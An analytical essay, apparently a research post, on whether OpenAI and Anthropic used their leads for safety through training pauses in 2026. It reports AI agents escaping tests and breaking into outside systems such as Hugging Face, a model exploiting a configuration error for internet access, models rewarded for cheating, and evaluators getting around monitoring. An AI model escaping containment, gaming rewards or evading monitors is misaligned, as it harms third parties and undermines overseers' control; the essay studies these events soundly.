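Most of these cases involve reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. This stage usually follows pretraining, and the tasks come in packages called environments.

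### Stopping after an incident

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped frontier models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

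OpenAI probably did not have much of a lead. In June its best public model was a point behind Anthropic's on Epoch's index. It had the stronger Astra in development, but it could not know what unreleased models Anthropic had. Two weeks of progress adds about half a point on that index, so public scores can't show whether any rival gained.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, slowed down at about the same time, without any agreement between the two labs. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, as well as higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of that training. Because both labs slowed down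 together, these pauses are weak evidence about whether a lab would hold back while its rival kept going, which is what spending a lead requires.

On 14 August, Anthropic said publicly that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's halt four days later and added that neither company was stopping altogether. Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August and released Fable 5.1 the next day. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argued that the release did not contradict the pause, because the model had probably finished training some time before.

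Both companies used most of the time for repairs. OpenAI isolated its training environments from the internet and from one another, and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Many experiments on Astra, including safety experiments, had to wait for the new environments, although OpenAI moved the safety experiments first. It also collected evidence about alignment from smaller runs. In later tests that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

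Anthropic reported one piece of research that comes closer to the safety work people want labs to use a lead for. Its researchers suspected that models become reckless when training rewards them for cheating. To test this, they trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. It broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment gave the company a specific fault to look for, but running it didn't require a pause.

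OpenAI had to stop again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time it suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found several. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. In an earlier review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found ways around its monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

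OpenAI was ahead this time, by two points or about seven weeks on Epoch's index, so the pause may have used up around a fifth of its lead. The pause improved containment, but that does not show whether the models themselves can be trusted. OpenAI also did not choose the timing of the pause.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra differs because OpenAI held back the release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it took second place on the Artificial Analysis index behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which was already first. Releasing GPT-6.1 might have kept OpenAI in front, but nobody outside the company can tell, and the September ranking came from a different index.

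A lab that shelves a release loses sales, but its research may not slow down, because it can keep studying the model and perhaps using it. Shelving the release may even protect the lab's lead, because rivals can't copy an unreleased model's answers.

### Slowing down without one

Anthropic slowed some of its work in April, before any of the summer's incidents became known. It had been producing new training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company froze all changes to its main environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, found problems in more than 10% of the environments, and fixed those before using them again.

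In the same month, Anthropic made security a priority for the whole company. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped work on most new product features, and temporarily took some researchers off model training. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

Anthropic was probably ahead at the time, because it already had Mythos Preview. Its actions then look more like spending a lead than anything either company did in the summer. But it froze changes to environments, which is much less than stopping training, and it also had a commercial reason to do so, because models that cheat on tasks are worse products. The security work partly protected the lead, since the theft of Mythos would have ended it. Anthropic described the freeze in detail at the end of August, much too late to encourage a rival to do the same.

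The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

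On public evidence the leading company is between a few weeks and three months ahead, so a six-week pause equals between nearly half of that lead and all of it. The lead will probably shrink by less than six weeks, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research that will make up some of the time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported this continued research. It also reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Advocates of spending a lead have this kind of use in mind, although some of the time has gone to fixing more than 18,000 security flaws.

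Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, which gives people time to examine it first. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed that labs automate research only with models at least nine months old, which would be a far longer wait.

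Nobody can yet say whether rivals will gain from the delay. OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They also wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### The commercial pull

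Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The listing raised about $81 billion, the most in history, but the share price had fallen below the offer price the week before the announcement. UNN attributes the shortness of the 14-day delay to pressure from investors, who want new models quickly. This is plausible, but it is UNN's interpretation, and Amodei did not say it. He has written that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

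Both companies were already preparing to sell shares when they paused in August, so the prospect of a listing did not prevent short halts. Those halts were also fairly cheap. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, although this leaves out the delays to its research. But investors well beyond the labs would have reason to object to a halt of several months, because about 40% of the value of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios.

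A longer lead would remove only some of this pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attributes a lab's excessive speed to impatience, harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. A lab with a two-year lead would have less to fear from rivals, but it would still want revenue soon, and other people would still bear much of the harm from a disaster.

Competition for researchers can push labs towards caution. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone without the August pause. But Jacob Coxon left Anthropic about a week after it disclosed its own pause, saying that both labs were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Axios reported.

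The prisoner's dilemma that Axios described may be the wrong comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain. If so, rivals might slow down too if the leader did. The overlap in August is weak evidence for this, because both labs were responding to break-ins by their own models. But OpenAI's openness did set off the search that led to Anthropic's pause.

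### Short halts and long ones

These cases suggest that a lab can stop quickly. OpenAI halted some work immediately after the July attack and has since adopted a standard procedure for stopping. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. A lab with such procedures might not need months to wind down, which would make a late slowdown easier to time.

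A break-in, however, is an unmistakable reason to stop, while the evidence that a model has reached the roadmap's pause point is much less clear. Freedman told Axios that how long the labs' efforts lasted would depend partly on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. A company can test whether a gap in its network is closed more easily than whether a model is aligned, so managers under commercial pressure could more easily persuade themselves that they had done enough alignment work.

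Labs sometimes stop before harm occurs, as Anthropic did in April and again in November. But the halts have been short. No lab has held back for as long as the 3.6 months that Bostrom assumed for the most productive stage of safety work, and none has announced that it will let a rival overtake it if the work takes longer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign. She thinks a lab should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, however long that is.

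Anthropic has promised to do something similar with its next model, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders would learn the most from an extension if OpenAI or Google had taken the lead by then, because Anthropic would be choosing to fall further behind. If Anthropic is still ahead, an extension would be much less risky and would reveal less about what it would do in a close race.
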